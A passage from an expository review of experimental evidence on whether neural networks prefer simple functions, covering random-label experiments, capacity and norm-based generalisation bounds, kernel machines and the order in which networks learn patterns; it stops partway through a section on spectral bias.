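# Do neural networks prefer simple functions? The experimental evidence on simplicity bias and generalisation

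## Generalisation, memorisation and the meanings of "simple"

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "frog", through layers of arithmetic that use many adjustable numbers called weights. The weights are set by a training procedure, nearly always some version of stochastic gradient descent (SGD). It takes a small batch of labelled examples, measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, repeating this many thousands of times. Large networks often have more weights than training examples and can fit almost any labels, including meaningless ones. Yet after training on real data, they usually predict new cases well. A common explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find a simple function among the many that fit the training data. Researchers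 have tested this idea experimentally for about a decade, and their conclusions depend a good deal on how they define "simple".

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, such as aeroplanes, frogs and trucks. Researchers train a network on most of the photographs and keep the rest back. The training error is the fraction of training photographs that the network mislabels. The test error is the same fraction for the photographs it has not seen, and it estimates the error on any new data from the same source. The difference between the two is the generalisation gap. A small gap does not show that a network has learned anything, since one that guesses at random gets about 90% of both sets wrong and has almost no gap. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) uses "generalisation error" for the gap,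 while other authors use it for the error on unseen data. The two are equal when the training error is zero.

A network interpolates when it fits every training example, including any with wrong labels. Memorisation is narrower and means fitting a label that could not be predicted from the other examples, such as "truck" for a picture of a frog. A network can interpolate 50,000 correctly labelled examples while memorising very few of the labels.

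Networks that fit the same training data almost perfectly can still perform very differently on new data. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained a nine-layer image network on CIFAR-10, changing only the scale of the random starting weights. In one series, every setting passed 99.5% training accuracy, but test accuracy ranged from 58.6% to 85.0%. The training labels cannot explain the difference, because all the networks fitted them. A learning method's inductive bias is whatever makes it settle on one function rather than another when both fit the training data, and here the starting weights were evidently part of it. Their influence depends on the rest of the training procedure. Das and colleagues had chosen a low learning rate (small steps) as a diagnostic. Under a well-tuned standard recipe, the dependence on the starting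 scale disappeared and test accuracy reached 94.2%.

### A function as a table of 128 outputs

Several of the studies use Boolean functions, whose inputs and output are all 0 or 1, because the possible functions on a short string of bits can at least be counted, whereas nobody can list the functions that a network might have learned from photographs. With seven input bits there are 2^7 = 128 possible inputs, so a function is a table with 128 rows and a 0 or 1 in each. That makes 2^128 functions, about 3.4 × 10^38.

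Suppose the training data consist of 64 of the rows. A function that fits them exactly can take any values on the other 64, which are hidden from the learner, so 2^64 functions fit, or about 1.8 × 10^19. Nearly all of them are useless for prediction, and only about one in 220 billion gets more than nine-tenths of the hidden rows right. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) used this set-up and included for comparison a learner with no bias, which picks at random among the functions that fit. That learner did no better than chance on the hidden rows, whatever the target function.

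So a learner needs a bias. But no bias is good for every problem, a result known as the no-free-lunch theorem. The proof is short in the seven-bit case. With the 64 training rows fixed, there are 2^64 ways to complete the table. For any hidden row, these completions can be grouped into pairs that differ only in that row. Whatever a learner predicts for the row, it is right for one member of each pair and wrong for the other. Averaged over all completions, any learner therefore scores 50% on the hidden rows. A learner that does better than chance when the true function is simple must do worse than chance on some other functions.

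The no-free-lunch theorem is often taken as bad news for general-purpose methods. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) reply that averaging over all possible tables is wrong, since real problems do not arrive as random tables. To support this, they used trained networks as compressors. If a network gives the right label a high probability, a suitable code can record that label in a fraction of a bit. The total length is then the sum of those fractions plus the bits needed to write down the network. For the image collections CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and for most of the spreadsheet-like datasets they tried, this total was well below the number of bits needed to list the labels directly, which would almost never happen with random labels. The theorem therefore leaves room for a bias that works on a wide range of real problems, but it does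 not identify that bias.

### The expectation that large networks overfit

The older answer was to limit what the network could express. Capacity measures how many different labellings of a dataset a class of models can fit. Straight lines that divide a plane in two have low capacity, quadratic curves have more, and polynomials of every degree together have unlimited capacity. A neural network's capacity rises with its number of weights, but in general the number of parameters is not a reliable guide to capacity. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) gives the textbook counterexample of the sine curves sin(αx), which have one parameter but unlimited capacity, because a wave of high enough frequency can fit almost any pattern of labels.

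Low capacity limits how large the true error of a function that fits the training data is likely to be. In the simplest version of this guarantee, if a class contains N functions and one of them fits m randomly drawn examples perfectly, then with probability 1 − δ its true error is at most (ln N + ln(1/δ))/m. In the seven-bit example, with 64 examples and a class of 1,000 functions, the error is at most about 15%, with 95% confidence. With all 2^128 functions in the class, the bound is above 1, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

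Statisticians concluded from such results that a class that is too small misses the pattern (it underfits), while a class that is too large also fits the accidents of the sample and so predicts badly (it overfits). Strictly, without low capacity the theory's guarantee no longer holds, but good predictions remain possible, as Sterkenburg and colleagues are careful to point out. In practice, people tended to take the theory to mean that a large class would fail.

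Before 2016, the common belief was that a network with more parameters than training examples would overfit without regularisation. This standard precaution covers any addition to training that confines it to a more manageable set of solutions. Weight decay penalises large weights. Dropout switches off randomly chosen internal signals at each step. Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training examples, such as cropped or brightened photographs, and early stopping halts training before the fit is complete. Mingard and colleagues recall that the statistician Leo Breiman had already asked in 1995 why heavily overparameterised networks did not overfit, a question that the random-label study by Zhang and colleagues later made hard to avoid.

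*In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2014) provided some of the clearest early evidence on Breiman's side. The researchers trained networks with a single hidden layer (one layer of computing units between input and output), varying the number of hidden units. They used no regularisation and trained on shrunken images from CIFAR-10 and from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. On MNIST, 32 units were enough for zero training error. More units could not improve the fit, and on the capacity view they should have made prediction worse. Instead, the test error kept falling, and it did not rise even when the weights outnumbered the 50,000 training images.

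Neyshabur and colleagues tested whether larger networks did better simply because they could represent the true labels better. They replaced those labels with the predictions of a tiny trained network, with 4 hidden units for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10. Even a small network could represent the new labels perfectly, so larger networks had no advantage in that respect. Test error still kept falling as networks grew beyond the size needed for zero training error. When the researchers scrambled 5% of the new labels to give the larger networks noise to fit, they saw no significant overfitting. Adding weight decay improved the results slightly but did not change the trend. The result also did not seem to depend on the random batches of SGD, since a method that used the whole training set at every step behaved almost identically.

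These were shallow networks on 100-pixel images, and 5% is not much noise, but the experiment still counts against the idea that the number of weights is what keeps a network from overfitting. Neyshabur and colleagues pointed out that most of the weight settings with zero training error would predict very badly, so the optimisation must lead to solutions of low "complexity" in some sense. They said they did not know which sense, but guessed that it was the size of the weights, by analogy with a simpler model that they could analyse.

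That guess also changes what "simple" describes. It now refers to a single function, or a single setting of the weights, whereas capacity is a property of a whole class of functions. Sterkenburg and colleagues observe that a small class can consist entirely of complicated functions, and that the classical guarantee still applies to it. Researchers disagree about whether simplicity in the second sense explains generalisation, and their disagreement is hard to follow without knowing which measure each study used.

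### Measures of simplicity

The oldest candidate is description length, the number of bits needed to specify a function in a chosen code. Its ideal form is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints the function's table. Most tables have no description much shorter than themselves, because there are far fewer short programs than tables. By Goldblum and colleagues' count, at most one 128-bit table in 512 has a program at least ten bits shorter than the table. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, and its value depends on the programming language. The choice of language matters little for long strings, but 128 bits is not long, and a line of Python that prints a very regular table can take up more bits than the table does.

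Experimenters therefore use a compression algorithm as a stand-in. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) list the inputs in numerical order, join the outputs into one string, and apply a Lempel-Ziv method, which cuts the string into "words", each the shortest stretch that has not already occurred. The score for a 128-bit string is seven times the number of words, averaged over reading forwards and backwards, except that a constant string scores 7. For example, the function that copies the last input bit gives the string 010101..., which splits into three words (0, then 1, then the rest, which repeats what came before) and so scores 21. Entropy, a cruder measure, depends only on the proportions of zeros and ones, and by that measure the same string is as complex as possible. The Lempel-Ziv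 score depends on the order of the inputs, which is not part of the function, though Valle Pérez and colleagues judge the effect negligible for simple orderings.

Sensitivity measures how readily a function's output changes when its input does, regardless of how the function is described. It is the number of single-bit flips that change the output, averaged over all inputs. A constant function scores 0, and a function that copies one bit scores 1. For the majority vote of three bits, no single flip changes the output when all the bits agree, which happens in two of the eight inputs. In the other six, flipping either of the two majority bits changes it, so the average is 6/8 × 2 = 1.5. Parity, which is 1 when the number of ones is odd, changes with every flip, so the parity of seven bits scores 7, the maximum for a seven-bit function. A random truth table on seven bits typically scores about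 3.5. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) divides sensitivity by the number of input bits to compare inputs of different lengths, and on that scale a random function scores about 1/2.

Frequency is closely related to sensitivity. A function of a continuous quantity can be written as a sum of waves, and it counts as simple if the low-frequency waves dominate. For Boolean functions, parities take the place of waves, and a parity over k bits has frequency k. If 0 and 1 are written as +1 and −1, the parity of several bits is their product, and the majority of a, b and c is (a + b + c − abc)/2. The squared coefficients put three-quarters of the total weight on frequency 1 and one-quarter on frequency 3, so the average frequency is 1.5. This is also the function's sensitivity, and the two are equal for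 every Boolean function.

Weight norm, the candidate that Neyshabur and colleagues favoured, is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. It describes the function only indirectly, because a network can compute the same function with different weights. A common type of unit passes positive signals on and blocks negative ones. Multiplying such a unit's incoming weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten changes no output. If the unit has a single weight of 1 on each side, this raises the norm from about 1.4 to about 10. To measure a function, therefore, one has to use the smallest norm with which a given architecture can compute it.

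The last measure is closeness to a linear function, which is the number of the 128 rows that the best linear rule gets right. A linear rule multiplies each input bit by a fixed number, adds up the results, and compares the total with a threshold. Copying a bit and the majority of three are both linear, so they score 128. For parity, the best linear rule answers "odd" when the input has at most three ones and "even" otherwise. It is right on 84 rows, compared with an average of 64 for random guessing.

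| Function of seven bits | Description | Average sensitivity | Rows right under the best linear rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | very short | 0 | 128 |
| Copy the last bit | short | 1 | 128 |
| Majority of the first three bits | short | 1.5 | 128 |
| Parity of all seven bits | short | 7 | 84 |
| Typical random table | about as long as the table | about 3.5 | differs from table to table |

The measures often agree roughly. Valle Pérez and colleagues compared several of them on functions drawn from networks with random weights and found that all of them correlated, though they picked up different regularities. The researchers left open which measure best captures the regularity of real-world data. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), the preprint of the 2025 paper, Mingard, Rees and colleagues added that, as far as they knew, nobody had made such comparisons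 on image collections like MNIST and CIFAR-10.

These measures disagree about parity. It can be defined in one short sentence, so by description length it is much simpler than a random table, but it has the highest possible sensitivity, twice that of a typical random function. Bhattamishra and colleagues note that low sensitivity implies low Kolmogorov complexity, but the reverse is not always true. The Lempel-Ziv estimate for parity falls in between. The algorithm splits parity's table into thirteen words, for a score of 91, because it detects repeated stretches but does not count. A network that prefers short descriptions should find parity early, while one that prefers low sensitivity should find it only after nearly all other functions.

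## Networks that fit random labels (2016)

Neyshabur and colleagues had scrambled 5% of the labels in one of their experiments and seen little harm. In November 2016, Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Google Brain, gave every training picture a random label. They then trained standard image networks with the same settings that they used for the true labels. A picture of a dog might be labelled "aeroplane", and nothing in the picture could help predict that. The networks still fitted nearly every label. This surprised the researchers, since one would expect training to stall or at least slow down a good deal.

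The method adapts the randomisation test from statistics, which repeats an analysis after shuffling the data to destroy a pattern. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2021) explained its purpose more plainly in *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, an updated version of the same paper. A quantity proposed to explain good generalisation can be computed for a network trained on true labels and for one trained on random labels. If it is the same for both, it cannot be the explanation, because only the first network generalises.

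### Six versions of the same pictures

Most of the experiments used CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training pictures. The labels ranged from true to fully random. In the partly corrupted sets in between, each label had a probability p of being replaced by a class drawn at random. (The draw sometimes picks the correct class, so p = 0.5 leaves about 55% of the labels correct.) Three other versions changed the pictures but not the labels. In the first, the researchers applied a single fixed shuffle of the pixels to every picture in both the training and test sets. In the second, they applied a different shuffle to each picture. In the third, they replaced the pictures with Gaussian noise that had the same mean and variance as the real pixels.

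The researchers trained reduced versions of Google's Inception and of AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest. Both are convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small filters. The researchers also trained two multilayer perceptrons, in which each unit connects to every unit in the next layer and nothing in the design treats neighbouring pixels as related. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 without weight decay, dropout or data augmentation. Batch normalisation rescales the signals between layers.

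| Network | Weights | True labels, training | True labels, test | Random labels, training | Random labels, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small Inception without batch normalisation | 1,649,402 | 100% | 82.00% | 100% | 10.12% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Perceptron, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
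| Perceptron, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Random guessing among ten classes gets 10%, so the networks trained on random labels had learned nothing useful. Changing only the labels raised the small Inception's generalisation gap from about 14 percentage points to about 90. Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020), in *Understanding generalization requires rethinking deep learning?*, concluded that a network's performance in training may reveal "nothing at all" about its performance on new data.

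Training with random labels took only a small constant factor longer than with true labels. The error took longer to start falling, but then fell quickly. Later studies found other differences in how networks learn real and random data. The error started falling sooner when the images were random pixels or Gaussian noise than when real images had random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because noise images differ more from each other than photographs of the same kind of object do, which makes it easier to give each one an arbitrary label.

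When only some of the training labels were random, the small Inception network always reached zero training error, and its test error rose steadily towards 90% as the share of random labels grew. At intermediate shares, the network fitted thousands of wrong labels and still classified new images better than chance.

The result also held on ImageNet, a much larger dataset with about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Trained on random labels, the full-size Inception V3 reached 95.20% training accuracy and 0.11% test accuracy, where chance is 0.1%. The researchers had not tuned any settings for the random labels and thought some tuning might well raise training accuracy to 100%.

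### Training without regularisers

To see how much of the networks' success depended on regularisation, Zhang and colleagues switched the regularisers off. On CIFAR-10 the small Inception got 89.05% of test pictures right with random cropping and weight decay, and 85.75% with neither. On ImageNet with true labels, the effect was larger:

| Regularisers on Inception V3 | Test accuracy (first guess correct) |
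|---|---|
| Data augmentation, dropout and weight decay | 77.84% |
| Data augmentation only | 72.95% |
| Weight decay only | 67.18% |
| None | 59.80% |

They concluded that explicit regularisation is neither necessary nor sufficient for generalisation. "Not necessary" is fair, since the unregularised network's accuracy of 59.80% is about 600 times the chance rate. But removing the regularisers raised the error from 22% to 40%, so they helped considerably, mostly through augmentation, which adds outside knowledge about how a photograph can change while its subject stays the same. Early stopping might have recovered some of the loss, since the unregularised network reached 63.16% accuracy during training before falling to 59.80%. A fair test, though, would have to choose the stopping point without using the test data.

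The evidence that regularisation is "not sufficient" is that most networks still fitted random labels with regularisers on. With weight decay, the small Inception and the larger perceptron reached 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-10, and with augmentation the small Inception reached 99.28%. Inception V3 with dropout and weight decay fitted 91.18% of ImageNet's random labels. AlexNet, the exception, fitted the true labels completely but failed to converge on the random ones when trained with its default weight decay. The researchers reported this failure but did not investigate it.

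In the CIFAR-10 experiments, architecture affected accuracy on new pictures more than any regulariser did. The three-layer perceptron had slightly more weights than the small Inception and fitted the same true labels just as completely, but it classified 52% of new pictures correctly, compared with 86% for Inception. This gap must come from inductive bias, because differences in training error or the number of weights cannot account for it.

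### Why the standard guarantees become empty

Statistical learning theory had several ways to bound the generalisation gap, and the random labels caused trouble for most of them. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of functions can fit coin tosses. Take the n training inputs x₁, ..., xₙ and toss a fair coin for each to get a sign σᵢ, which is +1 or −1. Then look for the function h in the class H, with outputs +1 or −1, that agrees best with the signs. Averaged over the tosses, its score is

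R(H) = average over σ of the largest value, for h in H, of (1/n) Σ σᵢh(xᵢ).

Full agreement scores 1 and agreement on half the inputs scores 0. If the class contains a single function, that function agrees with the coin flips on half the inputs on average, so R is 0. If the class contains a matching function for each possible pattern of signs, R is 1.

A standard theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class has a true error of at most its training error plus R, plus a small term, √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). The guarantee is useful when R is small. Jakubovitz, Giryes and Rodrigues (2018), in *Generalization Error in Deep Learning*, consider linear functions whose weights have a norm of at most α, on inputs with a norm of at most β. These functions output real numbers, so the guarantee changes slightly. Here R is at most αβ/√n, a formula that does not include the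 number of weights. For α = 10, β = 1 and 10,000 examples, this bound is 0.1.

Training on random labels comes close to measuring R directly. The definition of R uses two signs, while CIFAR-10 has ten classes, but it is easy to extend the definition to ten. Since the networks fitted random labels almost perfectly, their R must be close to 1, and the guarantee is then only that the error is at most about 100%.

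The same goes for the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way. For straight lines in a plane, it is 3. If a class of networks can label 50,000 training pictures in every possible way, its VC dimension is at least 50,000, and the guarantee based on it gives no useful bound on error unless there are far more examples than that.

Even without the functions that training would never reach, the class is evidently still large enough to fit random labels on the whole dataset, because SGD found functions that did so in ordinary training times. Zhang and colleagues informally call the size of the set of functions that a training procedure can find its "effective capacity".

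Another approach uses uniform stability, which is a property of the training algorithm. An algorithm is uniformly stable if replacing any one training example can change the error on any given input only slightly. Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, had earlier used this idea with Yoram Singer to bound the generalisation gap of SGD. But the definition covers the worst case over all datasets, so an algorithm's uniform stability does not depend on whether the labels make sense.

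Random labels show that SGD run to a complete fit is not uniformly stable. Suppose a network has fitted a picture with the random label "truck". If that picture is replaced with another and the network is trained again, the network has no information about the label and will get it wrong about nine times in ten, where before it was right. Replacing one picture has changed the expected error on it by about 0.9. Because uniform stability does not take the data into account, the guarantee is lost for the true labels as well. Weaker versions of stability do take the data into account, but the weakest is equivalent to bounding the generalisation gap itself, and researchers have found it hard to use.

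### How few weights are enough

The experiments showed that SGD can find weights that fit random labels. Zhang and colleagues also proved that such weights exist in quite small networks. For any n different inputs of d numbers each, and any n target values, a network with 2n + d weights and one hidden layer of rectified linear units can reproduce every target. These units are a common type that output zero when their input is negative.

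The proof constructs a network that projects every input onto a direction a in the input space, which turns each input into a single number. Nearly any direction gives n different numbers, because two inputs get the same number only if a is perpendicular to the difference between them. In increasing order, the projections are x₁ < x₂ < ... < xₙ, and a threshold bⱼ is placed just below each xⱼ, so that b₁ < x₁ < b₂ < x₂ and so on. For an input with projection x, hidden unit j outputs max(x − bⱼ, 0), which is zero for every input before the j-th and positive from the j-th onwards. The network's output is the sum of these values, each multiplied by an output weight wⱼ.

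The output weights can now be set one at a time. The first input activates only the first unit, so its label determines w₁. The second input activates the first two units, and w₁ is already fixed, so the second label determines w₂. Each later weight is set in the same way, without changing the outputs for earlier inputs. A solution always exists because xⱼ − bⱼ is never zero. The network uses d weights for the direction, n for the thresholds and another n for the output.

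Take three inputs with projections 1, 2 and 3, thresholds 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and labels +1, −1 and +1.

- For the first input, 0.5w₁ = 1, so w₁ = 2.
- For the second, 1.5 × 2 + 0.5w₂ = −1, so w₂ = −8.
- For the third, 2.5 × 2 + 1.5 × (−8) + 0.5w₃ = 1, so w₃ = 16.

For CIFAR-10, the researchers cropped the pictures to 28 by 28 pixels with three colour channels, so d = 2,352. A network with 102,352 weights could therefore fit any labelling of all 50,000 pictures, and the smallest network in the experiments had nearly twelve times as many. But nothing in the construction helps it predict labels for new inputs. In the example, a new input with projection 4 gets the output 11 only because of the slope left by the last correction. The construction would also fit the true CIFAR-10 labels perfectly, but there is no reason to expect it to do well on new pictures. The small Inception trained with SGD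 fits the true labels perfectly too, and it classifies 86% of new pictures correctly.

### Minimum-norm solutions

Zhang and colleagues studied linear models to see how a training method could determine which perfect fit a model reaches, because the solution SGD finds in a linear model can be calculated exactly. A linear model multiplies each feature of an input by a weight and adds up the results. If it has at least as many weights as there are examples, and the examples are not redundant, it can fit any labels, usually in infinitely many ways.

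Suppose a linear model has one training example, with features (1, 2) and target 5. The weights (1, 2) fit it, since 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, and so do the weights (5, 0). For a new input (2, 1), the first pair predicts 4 and the second predicts 10. SGD that starts from zero finds the first pair. Each step adds a multiple of the training input to the weights, so the weights stay on the line through (0, 0) and (1, 2), and (1, 2) is the only point on that line that fits the example.

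The argument is the same for n examples. Write the inputs as the rows of a matrix X and the targets as a list y. Starting from zero, SGD always has weights of the form w = Xᵀα, a combination of the training inputs. If these weights fit the data, then Xw = y, so XXᵀα = y, which has exactly one solution. Any other weights that fit the data differ from w by some v that is perpendicular to every training input, and therefore to w. By Pythagoras, their squared norm is ‖w‖² + ‖v‖², so SGD finds the fit with the smallest norm without any penalty on large weights. This result depends on starting from zero, because training never changes the part of the starting weights that is perpendicular to the training inputs.

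The equation for α depends on the inputs only through their products with one another. Replacing these products with another measure of similarity, called a kernel, allows the same linear algebra to fit curved functions. The researchers used a Gaussian kernel, for which similarity falls with distance along a bell curve. For MNIST's handwritten digits, solving the equation took under three minutes on a 24-core workstation and gave a test error of 1.2%. The error fell to 0.6% when the researchers first passed the images through Gabor wavelets, which are filters that pick out edges and strokes. Regularisation improved neither result. On CIFAR-10, a Gaussian kernel on the raw pixels gave an error of 46%. Preprocessing the images with a convolutional network with 32,000 random, untrained filters reduced the error to 17%, and regularisation reduced it by another two percentage points.

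This seemed to support the guess by Neyshabur and colleagues that small weights are the relevant kind of simplicity. Fits that predict badly are also easy to build, for instance by forcing the model to give random labels on the test set, and they have much larger norms than the minimum. But Zhang and colleagues pointed out a counterexample in their own MNIST results. Wavelet preprocessing raised the norm of the solution from about 220 to about 390, yet it halved the error. They called the minimum norm "only a very small piece of the generalization story".

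A weakness of the comparison is that the two norms belong to different sets of features. Multiplying every feature by ten shrinks the norm tenfold without changing any prediction. So the counterexample is evidence against using weight norm to compare models with different representations. It does not settle whether the smallest-norm fit within one representation tends to be a good one. Even if that fit is usually good, the choice of representation had the larger effect in these experiments, and the norm cannot be used to make that choice.

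### The same behaviour without deep networks

The kernel results also make it unclear how much any of this depends on depth. *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning* (Belkin, Ma and Mandal, 2018) tested kernel machines on six real datasets and two artificial ones. A kernel machine predicts by comparing a new input with every training input and adding up the similarities, each multiplied by its own coefficient. It resembles a two-layer network in which only the second layer is trained. The researchers solved for the coefficients that fit the training data exactly, and found that the test error was the lowest, or close to the lowest, that they could get by any method, including early stopping.

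They then added label noise. One artificial dataset had two overlapping classes, so even a perfect rule would be wrong 15.9% of the time. Kernel machines that fitted every noisy label came within five percentage points of the best possible error. On MNIST, with 80% of the labels corrupted, they still did well above chance. Norm again failed to track performance. Corrupting 1% of the labels in a cleanly separable artificial dataset raised the norm of the solution more than tenfold but barely affected its accuracy. Belkin and colleagues also proved that, for Gaussian kernels and noisy labels, the norm of a fitting solution must grow faster than any power of the number of examples. Most error bounds for kernel machines grow with a power of the norm, so they become useless as data accumulate.

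Their version of the random-label test compared the Gaussian kernel with the Laplacian kernel, whose similarity function has a sharp peak instead of a smooth top. The table shows how many passes through the training data each kernel needed to fit the data completely. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and TIMIT contains recorded speech sounds.

| Kernel and labels | MNIST | SVHN | TIMIT |
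|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian, original | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| Laplacian, random | 7 | 21 | 4 |
| Gaussian, original | 20 | 46 | 7 |
| Gaussian, random | 873 | 1,066 | 22 |

The Laplacian kernel behaved much like the neural networks, needing between 1.3 and 2.6 times as many passes for random labels as for true labels. The Gaussian kernel needed over 40 times as many on MNIST. Yet the two kernels did about equally well on test data, with or without added noise. So the ease with which a method fits random labels is a poor guide to how well it generalises. Zhang and colleagues had similarly argued that, because networks remain easy to optimise when there is nothing to learn, whatever makes optimisation easy cannot be the reason they generalise.

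Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, repeated the test with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Their process gives some probability to functions of almost any shape, but most of it to smooth ones. On CIFAR-10 with random labels, it reached 100% training accuracy and 10.4% test accuracy. On the true labels, it reached 72.8% in training and 54.3% on the test set. The 2016 networks had fitted all the true training labels, so this was not quite the exact reproduction that Wilson and Izmailov described. The kernel machines of Belkin and colleagues are a closer match, as is the Gaussian kernel that Zhang and colleagues had used, which fitted every true CIFAR-10 label and classified 54% of the test images correctly.

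Unlike the earlier networks, the Gaussian process provides a number that separates real labels from random ones. This is the marginal likelihood, the probability that the model assigns to the training labels before being fitted to them. Wilson and Izmailov estimated it on two classes of CIFAR-10 and found that it fell steadily as they corrupted more labels. A similar estimate for a neural network with a distribution over its weights also fell. In their view, the 2016 result is not puzzling, because a good model can fit nearly anything, including noise, while giving noise a low probability in advance.

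### What the random labels leave open

The 2016 experiments show that a network can memorise 50,000 arbitrary labels, but they don't show that it learns real labels the same way. If the small Inception had only memorised its true labels, it would have scored 10% on new pictures, not 86%. It must still have memorised some of them. It gets 14% of new pictures wrong, so it would presumably have got about 14% of its training pictures wrong too, had each been left out of training. Since it fitted them all, roughly that share of the true labels counts as memorised.

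The study ruled out some explanations for generalisation but left simplicity bias as a possibility. It did not measure simplicity, and it noted that "we have yet to discover a precise formal measure" by which such large models are simple.

Belkin (2021) observes in *Fit without fear* that the negative result does not fully rule out guarantees whose capacity term depends on the training data. Such a guarantee might cover only functions that fit the observed labels by a wide margin. Its capacity term could then be small for true labels and large for random ones, which is enough to be consistent with the random-label experiment.

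Belkin thinks that the experiments with noisy kernel machines make this way out implausible as well. If a perfect rule could tell two classes apart, but a fraction q of both the training and test examples get labels chosen by coin toss, no rule can have a test error below q/2. A kernel machine that fits all the noisy labels has zero training error and a test error only a little above q/2, so its generalisation gap is about q/2. A correct bound on the gap must be at least that large, and a useful one must be below 1/2, the error of guessing. With q = 0.8, the bound would have to lie between 40% and 50%. The constants and logarithms in typical bounds make such precision hopeless, and it is not clear how their capacity terms could reflect how noisy the labels are. Belkin also cites later proofs that bounds of this type cannot work in certain settings.

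In their 2021 update, Zhang and colleagues do not repeat the remark about the missing formal measure. They list work done since 2016, including tighter bounds, studies of the implicit effects of training algorithms, and evidence that very large models can fit noisy data and still predict well. They concluded overall that a full mathematical account remained a challenge.

In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) goes much further and claims that understanding deep learning never required any rethinking. The formal measure, on this view, is description length, and the guarantee that goes with it is decades old. Before seeing the data, fix a code that gives every function a description in bits. With probability 1 − δ, a function with a description of C bits then has a true error of at most

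training error + √((C ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n)),

apart from a small correction for marking where the description ends. The size of the class does not come into it. Only the function that training has found needs a short description, and one can estimate that by compressing the trained network and looking at the size of the file.

This measure passes the random-label test. Recording 50,000 random labels in ten classes takes about 166,000 bits, so a network that reproduces them nearly always needs at least that many. The second term is then about 1.07, so the bound guarantees nothing. If a network fitted the true labels and could be compressed to 10,000 bits, the term would be about 0.26. Wilson cites a 2022 result in which researchers used a refined bound of this type to show, with 95% confidence, that a network with millions of weights had an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10.

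Noisy labels are still a problem for this bound. In Belkin's two-class example with q = 0.2, a tenth of the labels are wrong, and a function that fits them all has to encode which ones. That alone takes about 0.47 bits per example, enough to raise the bound to 40%, while the kernel machines come close to the best possible error of 10%. At q = 0.8 the bound is 58%, which is worse than guessing. The bound correctly rises as labels become noisier, but it greatly overstates the harm done by fitting the noise. It also applies to whatever function training produces, and no bound of this kind explains why training should produce one with a short description when so many of the alternatives have long ones.

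## What networks learn first (from 2017)

Zhang and colleagues had mostly compared networks at the end of training, when they fitted true and random labels about equally well. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) compared networks during training instead, using MNIST and CIFAR-10 with random labels or random pixels as noise. Training on real data looked quite different from training on noise. The two should have looked alike if the networks stored real examples one at a time, as they have to with noise.

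One sign was that real examples differ in difficulty. The researchers trained a perceptron 100 times, each time for one pass through the data with new starting weights and a new order of examples, and counted how often it got each of 1,000 examples wrong. With real data, it got many examples right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time. With random pixels, error rates varied only as much as they would by chance if all the examples were equally hard. With random labels on real pictures, they varied slightly more than that, probably because the pictures still had features in common.

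The researchers also calculated how much a small change to one training example would affect the network's average error later on. In a tiny network trained on 1,000 shrunken images of digits, only a minority of real examples had much influence, while with random data nearly all of them did. One would expect this if the network learns patterns, because other threes can substitute for a typical 3, while an example with an arbitrary label has no substitute.

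Arpit and colleagues measured simplicity with the critical sample ratio, which is the share of pictures for which a search finds a way to change the network's prediction by altering each pixel by at most 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 255. It resembles sensitivity, but it is based on the worst small change instead of an average over all of them. The ratio on held-back pictures was higher for networks trained on noise, and it rose during training for both real and random data.

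When the researchers randomised between 20% and 80% of the labels, accuracy on held-back pictures peaked before the network had fitted most of its training labels. Accuracy then fell while the critical sample ratio rose sharply. The network evidently learned the general pattern first and fitted the exceptions afterwards.

Regularisation could slow the second stage. The researchers tried six kinds at a range of strengths, on true and on random labels. Dropout worked best, especially together with adversarial training, which also trains the network on pictures altered slightly to mislead it. Dropout greatly reduced the fit to random labels with little loss of accuracy on true ones. Zhang and colleagues had found that most of their regularised networks still fitted random labels. The two results are compatible because the effect depends on the strength of the regulariser and the length of training.

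### Slow waves before fast ones

The word "pattern" is vague, and two groups independently proposed a more exact description based on frequency. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, call the tendency to learn low frequencies first "spectral bias". Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Frequency Principle*, call it the "frequency principle".

Suppose a network with one hidden layer of rectified linear units is trained to fit y = sin(x) + sin(10x) for x between 0 and 2π, and its output starts near zero. Each unit is off below some threshold and on above it. A small shift in the threshold raises or lowers the network's output by the same amount at every input where the unit is on. Gradient descent therefore moves the threshold in proportion to the sum of the errors at those inputs.

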